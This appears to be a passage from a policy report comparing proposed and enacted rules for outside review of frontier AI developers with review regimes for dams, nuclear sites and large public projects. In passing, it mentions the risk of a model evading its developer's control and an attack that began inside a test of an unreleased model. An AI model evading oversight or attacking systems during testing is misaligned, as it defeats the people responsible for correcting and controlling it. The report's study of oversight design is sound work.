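In the June draft, one reviewer would have done both jobs. *The Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines an "audit and assessment" as a check of whether the developer complies with the law and a judgement of whether its safety measures are adequate. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that licensed verifiers would have carried out these reviews twice a year, and whenever the head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked. That official would have licensed the verifiers and received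 their reports.

Splitting the work seems sensible, because more firms have the auditing skills to check records against a framework than have the expertise to judge whether a model could evade its developer's control. But the split means that a developer with $3 billion in revenue would need only the compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act, however dangerous its models were.

Days before the June draft, President Trump signed an executive order on federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary, so the order doesn't compel a developer to submit a model or wait for the agencies' opinion. If Corvid took part and the agencies found a serious weakness, Corvid could still release the model unless some other law prevented it. Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed making government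 review mandatory.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the draft lists. Only the department could then try to stop the model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model immediately and defend the decision in court later. Anthropic's version gives companies more protection from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but a dangerous model could stay in use while the judge considered the evidence.

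The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create a shutdown power but no outside reviewer. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to tell the Department of Homeland Security about certain incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which helped inspire it, because the attack began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, is also drafting a bill on testing and auditing.

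Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published another outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act doesn't require them to hire an outside reviewer. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can follow it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

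Signatories promise to test their models for systemic risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip them if it looks early enough and can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests a public call for evaluators, open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

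The exception for a failed search is understandable because there are so few evaluators, but companies could abuse it. Corvid could offer a low fee and poor access, receive no acceptable applications and go ahead without an outside test. The Code also requires less than an external review. Outside evaluators test the model, but nobody outside the company has to judge whether the safety argument based on those tests is sound.

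The company reports its risk assessment to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release and publishes a summary only if that helps address systemic risks. The company initially decides whether the risk is acceptable, so an evaluator's bad result leads only to a report unless the AI Office acts on it.

The AI Act gives outside experts another way to raise the alarm. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", it can send the office a formal warning called a qualified alert. Several steps can follow:

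1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. The AI Office evaluates the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it. They can ask for technical access, including the source code.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission asks the developer to reduce the risk.
4. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
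5. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines give the Commission's requests force. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million. A single violation of the FRONTIER Act's ordinary review rules would have to last 600 days to incur the same penalty.

But the panel can only start the process. The Commission isn't obliged to investigate after an alert, or to take any later step. If a developer offers to fix the problem itself, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter, which would often be the quickest good outcome.

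The AI Act gave the Commission enforcement powers over these models from August 2026. It isn't clear whether the panel or the Commission had taken any of these steps by December.

### The texts compared

| Text and status in December 2026 | Who reviews? | Compliance or adequacy? | When? | Who sees the result? | What follows an adverse finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Auditor the developer hires | Compliance with the developer's framework | Yearly from 2028 | State officials and the public, with redactions | Attorney general may seek penalties for a breach |
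| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | State-certified verifiers and registered auditors | Depends on the standards the state adopts | When a developer chooses | Depends on the arrangement | No general duty on developers to act |
| New York RAISE Act (law, in effect from January 2027) | No required outside reviewer | Neither | Never | Nobody | Nothing, since there is no required review |
| FRONTIER Act, audit (bill) | Auditor the developer hires | Compliance with the developer's framework | Yearly | Federal and participating state officials; the public, with redactions | Attorneys general may sue over a breach |
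| FRONTIER Act, verifier (bill) | Licensed verifier the developer hires | Adequacy | At least every six months, and on request | Federal and participating state officials; the public sees a redacted report | Developer must respond; Secretary may halt a model if the danger is imminent |
| Great American AI Act (draft, since divided into separate bills) | Licensed verifier | Both | Twice a year, and on request | Head of the federal AI standards center | Verifier could refer violations for enforcement |
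| Executive order of June 2026 (in force) | Federal agencies | The agencies' own review | When a developer agrees | The agencies and the developer | Developer may release the model anyway |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Tests of the model | Before release | AI Office; the public sometimes sees a summary | Developer weighs the result; AI Office may follow up |
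| EU AI Act, scientific panel (law) | Independent experts, then the Commission | Risk from the model | After an alert | AI Office and Commission | Commission may ask for fixes or withdrawal, and fine a developer that refuses |

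## How does outside review work for dams, flood defences and nuclear sites?

The FRONTIER Act and several other AI proposals would let an official decide what to do about a reviewer's warning. Officials in charge of dams, flood defences and nuclear sites have received such warnings for decades, so there is a record of what they did.

The table starts with the reviews that are easiest to override.

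| Who reviews? | Who chooses them? | What happens to a finding? | What can go ahead anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels on US Army Corps of Engineers projects | An outside contractor hired by the Corps | The Corps answers each recommendation in writing | The project |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The US nuclear regulator | It goes on the public record of the licence application | The licence, once the committee has reported |
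| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The President, with the Senate's consent | The Energy Secretary publicly accepts or rejects it by a deadline | The work, even after a rejection |
| Consultants who inspect federally licensed dams | The dam's owner, with the regulator's approval | The owner submits a plan for repairs, and the regulator can order more | Normal operation, unless the regulator steps in |
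| Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation | Parliament gave it the job | The operator has to satisfy it | Nothing beyond the hold point |

The order is only rough. The Corps has to respond to its reviewers, while no statute requires the nuclear regulator to do so. But the reactor committee reports before the regulator decides on a licence, whereas the Corps has usually received its panels' findings after choosing a design.

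### Expert panels for the Army Corps

The US Army Corps of Engineers studies whether a levee or harbour is worth building and then usually manages the construction, so it has an interest in the answer. *Army Corps of Engineers* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recounts how the Corps lost people's trust. In the late 1990s critics accused the Corps of manipulating information to justify projects, and official investigators found manipulated economic analysis and a possible bias toward large construction projects. GAO later found that certain Corps studies from 1992 to 2002 had understated costs and overstated benefits.

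Congress failed to pass a water projects bill in 2002 because members disagreed about compulsory outside review of Army Corps of Engineers projects, according to Government Executive's *House panel backs independent review of Army Corps projects* (2003). Opponents said reviews would cost too much and give people a way to delay projects. In August 2005, Corps levees and floodwalls failed in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In 2007, Congress made outside review compulsory through sections 2034 and 2035 of the Water Resources Development Act.

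Section 2034 covers the studies that come before a project. Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, a study needs an outside panel if the project would cost more than $200 million, if the governor of an affected state asks for one, or if the Chief of Engineers, who heads the Corps, considers the study controversial. The Chief can exempt some routine or uncontroversial projects.

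The head of another federal or state agency that has to review the study can also ask for a panel, on the ground that the project would probably do significant harm to something the agency is responsible for, such as a fishery. The Chief has 21 days to decide and must publish the reasons for a refusal. The agency can appeal a refusal to the chairman of the White House Council on Environmental Quality.

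The US Army Corps of Engineers hires the National Academy of Sciences, or another independent non-profit that takes no side on federal water projects, to run the review. The contractor, not the Corps, picks the experts, following the Academy's conflict-of-interest rules. The federal government pays up to $500,000 per review, although the Chief of Engineers can waive the limit. The panel judges whether the Corps' methods, models and analyses are adequate.

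Before making a final decision, the Chief must consider the panel's recommendations and respond in writing to each one, whether or not the Corps adopts it, which is very close to a comply-or-explain duty. The Corps must publish the panel's report within seven days of receiving it, and its own response within three days of that response being delivered. Both also go to Congress and into the final decision document.

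The panel's deadline is normally 60 days after the public comment period ends, but the Chief can extend it. If the panel misses the final deadline, the Chief must complete the study "without delay" rather than wait for its report.

Section 2035 covers the design and construction of flood and hurricane defences. The Chief must arrange a safety review when public safety requires one, after considering factors such as whether a failure would threaten lives and whether the design has any backup. Reviewers look at the work before construction starts and at regular intervals until it ends, and the public can read their recommendations and the Corps' replies. But here the Chief selects the experts. The section also applies only to projects whose design or construction had begun by November 2014. For newer flood defences, a review during construction depends on the Corps' own policy.

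### What the panels changed

By January 2012, outside panels had reviewed 49 Corps studies at a cost of about $9 million, or roughly $184,000 each. The Corps had published final responses to 17 of these reviews, which made 274 recommendations. It had adopted 231, partly adopted 31 and rejected 12.

None of the Corps officials GAO interviewed knew of a study whose outcome had changed because of a review, although the 84% adoption rate suggests that the panels had a lot of influence.

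Of the 274 recommendations, 201 asked the Corps to add something to its report or explain something better, and it did so for 193 of them. GAO found only four cases in which the Corps reworked part of its analysis in response to a deeper criticism, and the Corps never said that the new analysis would change its decision. In one of the four cases, a project to restore islands in Chesapeake Bay, the extra work strengthened the argument for the plan the Corps already preferred.

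Some district officials said headquarters had pressed them to adopt recommendations even when this was burdensome and wouldn't affect the outcome. Agreeing to clarify a paragraph is also easier than writing a public refusal. A duty to explain rejections may therefore lead to a high adoption rate without changing many decisions.

Corps officials gave two explanations for the lack of effect. They said the Corps' internal reviewers were finding the same problems, which would leave the panels less to add. They also pointed to timing, since panels usually reported while the public was commenting on the draft study, after the Corps had chosen its preferred design.

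In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, for example, the panel thought a flood defence design the Corps had passed over might work better than the one it had chosen, and recommended a closer look. The Corps refused, replying that its comparison was sound and that more analysis was unlikely to show greater net benefits from the alternative. The Corps may have been right, but taking the advice would have meant reopening a finished decision.

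The Corps did better on the American River in California, where it brought in the panel early because the project was complex. The panel suggested three changes to the Corps' analyses and the calibration of its models, and the Corps had time to make them before it compared designs. The panel therefore had a chance to affect the choice of design, though this is one case and GAO doesn't claim that the Corps chose differently as a result.

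The Corps knew that early review was better, and the National Academy of Sciences had called it essential in 2002. But officials told GAO that they generally scheduled reviews late to avoid disrupting project timetables, and another section of the 2007 Act required them to finish most studies within two years. A later Corps circular, *Civil Works Review*, put quality "on equal footing with cost and schedule compliance", but that is hard to do when a local sponsor is paying part of the cost. In Green Bay, Wisconsin, officials said a review delayed a dredging plan by five or six months while the local sponsor was trying to win a grant that depended on it.

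The Corps also ran too many reviews, about twelve a year when the Academy had expected about five. One was on the Yuba River, where construction was already complete and the study was meant to settle how much the Corps owed its local partner.

The contractors who chose the experts were also less independent than the law suggests. They checked each expert for conflicts of interest, but the Corps took the contractors' word that they themselves had no conflicts on a particular project. One contractor, Battelle, ran 46 of the 49 reviews.

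Before outside panels existed, the Corps had an internal board that seems to have been tougher. The Board of Engineers for Rivers and Harbors reviewed thousands of studies from 1902 to 1992 and made unfavourable recommendations on more than half. GAO doesn't report how many of those projects the Corps then dropped. But the board considered whether a project should go ahead, while the outside panels mostly recommended improvements to the report.

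In 2014, after GAO's report, Congress raised the cost trigger from $45 million to $200 million. The Chief already had to consider starting a review at three points in a study, the last of which is when the Corps identifies its preferred design. Now, if the Chief doesn't start a review at one of these points, the Corps has seven days to tell Congress and publish the reasons. In January 2025 Congress removed the time limit that had made section 2034 a trial. GAO's figures predate these changes, so they can't show whether panels now report in time to affect decisions.

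### The reactor committee

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review and report on each application to build or operate a commercial nuclear power reactor before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides on it. The report becomes part of the public record of the application, except for any classified material.

The committee has up to 15 members, whom the NRC appoints for four-year terms. They question the applicant and the NRC's own staff, mostly in public, and then write to the Commission. Members who disagree with the majority can attach their own comments. The NRC's staff customarily reply in writing, though the Act doesn't require this. The Commission can issue a licence against the committee's advice.

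The committee's letters are public because of its best-known disagreement with its regulator. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. Engineers had little experience with the planned design, a fast breeder, and a small experimental reactor of that type had partly melted in Idaho the year before. In June the committee wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public.

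The Atomic Energy Commission issued a construction permit in August anyway. It reasoned that the companies could answer the open questions during construction, since they would need a second permission to operate the plant. It also declined to publish the committee's letter. The public learned of the committee's doubts because a dissenting commissioner had mentioned them to Congress. Labour unions challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961.

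Congress responded in 1957, long before the court case ended. It wrote the committee into law, made its review of power reactors compulsory and required it to report publicly. Congress didn't give the committee a veto, so a regulator could still ignore its findings, but the public would be able to see them.

In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the Fermi reactor and some of the fuel melted. The committee had warned in 1956 that people didn't yet understand this kind of reactor well enough, and the accident is at least consistent with that warning. It doesn't prove the committee was right. Nobody outside the plant was hurt, and the committee couldn't have mentioned the piece of metal in its letter because engineers added it to the design later.

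The committee has no veto, but like the panel in the Corvid example, it can influence both the applicant and the regulator because it reports before the licensing decision. This influence is hard to measure, because a problem that the applicant fixes early barely appears in the final letter.

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus its reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". He also told the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

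A president can't repeal the Atomic Energy Act, so the committee still has to report on each application. Supporters of the order can reasonably say that 15 experts shouldn't spend months on the fifth copy of a familiar design. But the committee has to look at a design to find out whether it contains anything novel. If NRC officials decide in advance which issues are noteworthy, the committee may not see the ones they misjudged.

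### A public answer by a deadline

The US Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons at sites that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mostly doesn't regulate. The Energy Secretary is the "operator and regulator" of these sites, according to the law quoted in Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). During the Cold War, the government kept outsiders away from this work to maximise production. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) reports that workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm. In 1988 Congress created the five-seat Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise the Secretary.

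The Board can't fine anyone or close a plant, but the Secretary can't quietly ignore its formal recommendations. The Atomic Energy Act sets out the steps:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The Board publishes the final recommendation. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer. The Board can allow up to 45 days more.
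3. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board can repeat or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to Congress.
4. For anything accepted, the Secretary has 90 days to send the Board a plan, with a possible extension of 45 days. If the work will take more than a year, the Secretary has to tell Congress why.

If the Board published a recommendation on 1 March and the Secretary accepted it on the last permitted day, 15 April, the plan would be due by 14 July. When the Board thinks a danger is severe or imminent, it sends its recommendation to the President, who decides.

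Recommendation 93-5 shows how long the last step can take. It concerned Hanford, in Washington state, where the government had produced plutonium and stored the liquid waste in 177 underground tanks. Some of the tanks gave off flammable gas, and others held chemicals that might explode if they became hot and dry enough. The Department of Energy didn't know exactly what was in many of the tanks. In July 1993 the Board said the department was sampling them too slowly. The Board wanted results from the most worrying tanks within two years and from the rest within three.

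The department accepted the recommendation and produced a plan in early 1994, but it couldn't keep to the schedule. In 1996 it wrote a new plan, which dropped the goal of sampling every tank by a fixed date and focused on the tanks where sampling would provide the most information about possible explosions. The Board agreed to the new plan and closed the recommendation in late 1999, more than six years after issuing it.

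It seems partly true that the department accepted a deadline, missed it and negotiated an easier one, and partly true that it found a better way to answer the question the Board cared about. The formal process did prevent the department from treating the recommendation as finished until the Board agreed.

The Energy Secretary can also reject the Board's recommendations. In 2019 Rick Perry rejected one about the safety of the tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. He replied publicly to the Board that work already under way would deal with the problem, and the facilities kept running.

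### When nobody fills the seats

The Secretary has to answer the Board's formal recommendations, but the Board normally needs a quorum of three members to issue them. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the Board fell to two members in January 2025, and that Patricia Lee became the only member when acting chairman Thomas Summers left on 18 October. A law passed in 2019 stops most members from staying on after their terms end, so the government can shrink the Board by not replacing them.

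After a year without a quorum, the Board can in effect offer the department only non-binding advice, according to a GAO report quoted by The Spokesman-Review. The Board reached the one-year mark in January 2026. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association said the White House had still not nominated the required number of members.

The Board's engineers continued to work. Before he left, Summers gave senior staff the power to require reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor. But without a quorum, nobody could issue a recommendation based on them that the Secretary had to accept or reject.

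The Board has also had trouble getting information. It is legally entitled to "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, staff and records. But Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board's chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that it had been refused unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns on nuclear weapons, connects the refusals with the department's effort to speed up weapons production. The department may have its own reasons, but without the schedules the Board can't easily arrange to observe the most dangerous work.

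### Oroville

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses private, state and local hydroelectric dams in the United States. It requires the owner of a large or dangerous dam to have an independent engineer inspect it every five years. The owner hires and pays the engineer, and FERC approves the choice. If the engineer recommends repairs, the owner must send FERC a plan and a schedule, and FERC can order more. The engineer's findings can carry a good deal of force because the owner needs a licence to generate electricity.

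The Oroville Dam in northern California, the tallest in the country, underwent both these inspections and state ones. On 7 February 2017 a large hole opened in the concrete chute of its main spillway, which was carrying far less water than it was designed to carry. The operators reduced the flow to limit the damage, and the lake rose until water poured over the emergency spillway for the first time. The water ran onto a bare hillside, which eroded so quickly that officials feared the spillway's concrete crest would collapse. On 12 February they told about 188,000 people downstream to leave. The crest held, and repairs cost more than $1 billion.

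A team of independent engineers published its investigation in January 2018 and blamed a long-term, systemic failure by the owner (California's Department of Water Resources), the regulators and the dam industry in general. The weaknesses went back to the 1960s. Parts of the chute rested on poor, weathered rock, although geologists had described the rock at the time. The builders had also laid drains that cut into the underside of the concrete slab, making it thinner. Cracks appeared above the drains soon after the spillway opened, and water came through them.

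Inspectors saw the cracks and the large flows from the drains for decades. Because the spillway kept working, people came to see both as normal, the same mistake people made with the Nimrod aircraft. The inspectors looked mainly at the condition of the concrete. To recognise the danger, they would have had to check the original drawings and geological reports to see whether the design was sound.

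Outsiders had also warned about the emergency spillway. In 2005 three environmental groups asked FERC to make the owner cover the hillside below it with concrete, because floodwater could erode the ground and threaten the crest. FERC's engineers concluded that the spillway met their guidelines, and the hillside stayed bare. The groups understood this danger better than the official reviewers did, but their request may have been easy to dismiss because they weren't FERC's appointed inspectors and it was part of a wider dispute over the dam's new licence.

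FERC changed its rules in December 2021, and the changes took effect in April 2022. Every ten years, at every second inspection, engineers must now carry out a comprehensive assessment, in which they study the original design and construction, work out how the dam could fail and estimate the risk. The inspections in between are lighter. The owner must also propose a team with the right mix of skills, where one engineer might once have been enough, and FERC must approve the team before work starts.

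These changes address what went wrong at Oroville, since a team that has to read the old geological reports is more likely to notice the bad rock. But the owner still chooses and pays the engineers, as factories did with their auditors under Gujarat's old system, and FERC's approval does little to reduce that conflict of interest.

FERC can also revoke a dam owner's licence. It did this to the owner of the Edenville Dam in Michigan in 2018, after years of demanding a larger spillway. The owner could no longer sell electricity from the dam, but FERC also lost its power to order repairs, and the dam still held back its lake. Responsibility for its safety passed to the state. In May 2020 the dam collapsed after heavy rain, and about 10,000 people had to leave their homes. Investigators traced the collapse mainly to loose sand in the embankment, so a larger spillway might not have prevented it.

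### Hold points at British nuclear sites

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can itself stop work at a nuclear site. Nobody may build or run a nuclear power station without a site licence, and ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence. Several of these allow ONR to divide the work into stages and forbid the operator to start the next stage without its consent. At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, the French company EDF needed ONR's consent to pour the concrete for the first reactor building, and received it in late 2018. An operator may also need consent to restart a reactor after a scheduled shutdown for maintenance and inspection.

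At each hold point the operator submits a safety case, and ONR's specialists decide whether it justifies the next step. ONR recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. Those companies can't choose a different regulator, so the payment doesn't give ONR the usual reason to please a client.

The licence also requires each operator to have a nuclear safety committee that includes people from outside the company. The operator must consult the committee on important safety documents. If it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and give its reasons. This is a comply-or-explain duty backed by a hold point, because the official who reads the explanation may also be able to refuse consent.

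EDF's Hunterston B power station in Scotland shows how this can hurt an operator. Each reactor's core was a stack of thousands of graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and control rods. Graphite cracks as it ages, and if enough bricks cracked, an earthquake might push the channels out of line and stop the control rods from dropping in to shut the reactor down. EDF's safety case therefore set a limit of 350 cracks. In March 2018 the company shut down Reactor 3 for an inspection, which found more cracks than expected. EDF later estimated that the total was above the limit.

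The reactor stayed off for almost two and a half years. EDF inspected more of the core and modelled how cracked bricks would move in an earthquake. In a new safety case, it argued that the control rods would still work with many more cracks than the old limit allowed. ONR accepted the argument in August 2020 and let the reactor run for a limited period. EDF closed it permanently in November 2021.

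Critics could say that EDF exceeded its limit and was given a higher one. ONR would answer that the old limit was never the point at which the reactor became dangerous, and that EDF had produced evidence for the new one. The reactor had no accident afterwards, but it ran too briefly to tell us much about who was right. The hold point clearly gave EDF a strong reason to do the inspections and modelling, because every month without a convincing argument was another month without electricity to sell. The Army Corps has the opposite incentive, since its projects move ahead if the panel is late.

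The main objection to hold points is that a slow, understaffed or overly cautious regulator can keep a safe plant idle, and the public may then get its electricity from a dirtier source. ONR also needs enough specialists of its own to judge an argument about cracked graphite, or its consent would add little to the company's opinion.

A hold point doesn't help with a fault that nobody has recognised. ONR could keep Hunterston shut because EDF had looked for cracks and had written down in advance a limit on their number. At Oroville, FERC had the authority to order repairs to the spillway, but the inspectors who saw cracks in it didn't tell FERC that the spillway was likely to fail.

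## How does outside review control the money for large public projects?

EDF worked hard on a new safety case for Hunterston because the reactor earned nothing while it stood idle. A government can put similar pressure on the people running a project it funds by withholding the money until an outside review is done. California, Norway and the United Kingdom all do this for large public projects, with very different results.

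### California's conditions on a railway

In November 2008, California's voters allowed the state to borrow $9 billion toward a high-speed railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The state's High-Speed Rail Authority would build it, and expected federal, local and private money to cover most of the cost. Under the ballot measure, Proposition 1A, and related state law, the Authority has to go through several steps before it can spend the bond money on construction:

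1. The Authority publishes a funding plan that says what a section of the line will cost and where all the money will come from.
2. An independent peer review group examines the plan and reports to the Legislature within 60 days.
3. The Legislature votes on whether to appropriate the money.
4. The Authority submits a second plan. With it comes a consultants' report on whether the Authority can finish the section, whether high-speed trains could use it, and whether the service would need a subsidy.
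5. The state's Director of Finance decides whether the plan is likely to succeed.

The consultants must be independent of everyone involved in the project except the Authority, which hires them. The peer review group is more independent of the Authority. Under the California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code section 185035*, the state treasurer and controller, whom voters elect separately from the governor, choose four of its eight members. Officials in the governor's administration choose the other four. The Authority must give the group any information it asks for, but the group can't block anything. Thompson (2013), the group's chair, told Congress in *Statement of Louis S. Thompson* that it had no staff, no budget and only five serving members, who received only their expenses.

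### "Cannot at this time recommend"

The group gave its most important advice in January 2012, when Governor Jerry Brown wanted the Legislature to release the first bond money that year. Palo Alto Online (2012) reported that the Authority was counting on $2.7 billion. The draft plan put the cost of the whole line at $98.5 billion. The group concluded that the plan "is not financially feasible" and said it "cannot at this time recommend" the appropriation (Los Angeles Times, *Review urges delay in borrowing billions for bullet train*). It reserved final judgement until it had seen the finished plan and knew more about who would pay for the later sections.

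The Authority called the report a "narrow, inaccurate and superficial assessment", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did $98.5 billion high-speed rail project just hit a wall in California?*. But three months later, the Authority published a revised plan that took some of the group's advice. High-speed trains would share tracks with commuter trains at both ends of the line, where the Authority had wanted four separate tracks. The Authority also set aside another $1 billion to improve those two ends. Thompson said 25 million passengers a year would benefit from these improvements even if the rest of the line never opened, compared with about one million on the existing trains through the Central Valley. The new cost estimate for the whole line was about $68 billion.

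The group was not the only influence on the Authority. Local transport agencies in Los Angeles and Orange County had also proposed sharing tracks, and residents near San Francisco fiercely opposed the four-track design. But the Authority needed the Legislature's vote within months, so it had good reason to address objections it had just dismissed.

The revised plan didn't solve the biggest problem, which was that the project could count on only about $12 billion in state bonds and federal grants, less than a fifth of the new cost estimate. Federal officials had warned that California might lose its grants if it waited. On 6 July 2012 the state Senate approved the money by 21 votes to 16, with 21 the minimum needed to pass.

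The later checks were weaker than they looked. In 2013 a judge found that the first funding plan broke the law because it didn't identify enough money for the section it covered. An appeal court reversed him in 2014. It reasoned that the plan was meant to inform the Legislature, which had gone ahead anyway, and that the Director of Finance would still have to approve a second plan. In 2016 the Legislature relaxed the test for that second plan, allowing a section to count as suitable for high-speed trains if they could use it after further planned investment. The Director approved the plan in March 2017. By then the Authority had been building for about two years, mostly with federal money, which didn't need his approval.

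### What happened to the group's later advice

The California High-Speed Rail Peer Review Group (2024) had issued 19 letters by March 2024. In that month's letter, it went through its earlier suggestions to the Legislature and recorded what had happened to them.

| Advice | Position in March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Appoint an inspector general for the project | Done |
| Publish costs and delays for each contract in a simple form | Restarted |
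| Check that the Authority has enough suitable staff | Some progress |
| Find enough money, from a source that is stable from year to year | Not done |
| Look for ways to make the Central Valley section cheaper | Not done |
| Divide the project into more manageable parts | Not done |
| Study what the state should learn for future large projects | Not done |
| Commission an independent review of whether the full line is worth building | The group was still asking for it |

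California had mostly followed the advice on improving oversight of the project, but had not acted on advice that might have reopened the decision to build it. One neglected suggestion was to ask whether a cheaper Central Valley line would be enough. The group pointed out that there would be no point in asking this once the Authority signed contracts for trains and electrification, which it was about to do.

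The group also wrote in its letter that four early construction contracts had grown from $3.1 billion to $7.9 billion. It said the Authority had awarded the main ones hastily and without adequate preparation, though it thought the current managers had learned from this. The full line would cost at least three times what the state had promised voters, take 15 to 20 years longer and carry about 70% as many passengers. It also lacked $93 billion to $99 billion in funding. The group thought few people would defend spending up to $35 billion on the Central Valley section alone, but nobody had the money for the rest. The group had warned more than ten years earlier that a section could be left stranded.

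In 2025 the Legislature promised the project $1 billion a year until 2045, which partly provides the stable funding the group wanted. It also ordered the Authority to publish a detailed funding plan for the Central Valley in its 2026 business plan. The inspector general found that the draft didn't comply, according to the California Senate Transportation Committee. The final version was much more complete, but *CalHSR IG Issues New Report on 2026 Business Plan* (Jeans-Gail, 2026) reports that the inspector general still found it unclear about changes to costs and dates. The inspector general's report gave an estimate of around $35.7 billion for the Central Valley section, according to KPBS (2026). The Authority acknowledged missing earlier reporting deadlines but said it had been open about the reasons.

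The federal government was the only funder that stopped paying. In 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration published a 310-page compliance review in which it found the California High-Speed Rail Authority in default on its grants and gave it 37 days to respond, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA Report Finds California High-Speed Rail Project in Default*. The government then cancelled about $4 billion in funding. The delays and funding shortfall were real, but the Trump administration had opposed the railway for years, so the review may have given officials grounds for a decision they already wanted to make.

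### Norway's two reviews

Norway had its own run of late and expensive projects in the 1990s. A government committee studied 11 of them and recommended outside review, according to *Background and history*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The scheme began in 2000 with a review of cost estimates. In 2005 the government added an earlier review of what to build, because it had come to see that choice as the state's most important decision about a project (NTNU's *Bakgrunn for ordningen*).

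The rules now cover most state projects expected to cost more than 1 billion kroner (roughly $100 million), or 300 million kroner for digital projects. *The State project model* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2025) sets out the two stages.

The first review, called QA1, comes before the Cabinet chooses a concept. Suppose a ministry wants to replace a ferry. It has to compare doing nothing with at least two fundamentally different solutions, such as a bridge and a better ferry service. The reviewers check this work, do their own cost-benefit analysis and recommend an option.

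The second, QA2, comes before the government asks parliament for the money. The reviewers examine the plan for managing the project, make their own estimate of how uncertain the cost is, and recommend a budget. The review usually takes two to five months. If the ministry hasn't supplied enough information, the review stops until it does. The Finance Ministry can excuse a project from QA1 if there is really only one way to do it, but it grants no exemptions from QA2.

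The Finance Ministry has a framework agreement with seven groups of consultants, and NTNU's *The quality assurance scheme* explains that a ministry proposing a project must use one of them to review it. That ministry and the Finance Ministry order each review together. The consultants still want future work from the state, but one of their two clients is the Finance Ministry, which worries most about overspending.

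The reviews also have a deadline in the annual budget process. A ministry can make its first bid for a new project in March based on its own plans, but the review must be finished before the ministry submits its final proposals in August, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance (2026). A late review therefore delays the request for money, whereas the US Army Corps of Engineers can finish a study without its panel's report.

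### The 50% and 85% estimates

Norwegian budgets use two figures from a range of possible costs. A project has a 50% chance of staying within the first, called P50, and an 85% chance of staying within the second, called P85.

Suppose the Cabinet chooses the bridge. The analysts list what could change its cost, such as the price of steel and the state of the rock on the far shore, and estimate how likely each outcome is. A computer then simulates the project 1,000 times, drawing a different combination of outcomes each time, and sorts the results from cheapest to most expensive. The 500th result, called P50, is 2.2 billion kroner, and the 850th, called P85, is 2.6 billion.

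The planners also list parts they could drop if money runs short. A simpler viewing platform and cheaper lighting would save 100 million. Parliament's budget is normally P85 minus these possible cuts, which comes to 2.5 billion here. The roads agency gets a lower target, normally P50, and has to try to build the bridge for 2.2 billion.

The 300 million between the two figures is a reserve, and the government has to decide who may release it. If bad rock pushes the cost to 2.35 billion, the agency needs permission to go over its target, but parliament doesn't need to vote again. If the cost is heading for 2.6 billion, the agency can make the cuts on its list and barely stay within the budget. At 2.8 billion, the government would have to go back to parliament.

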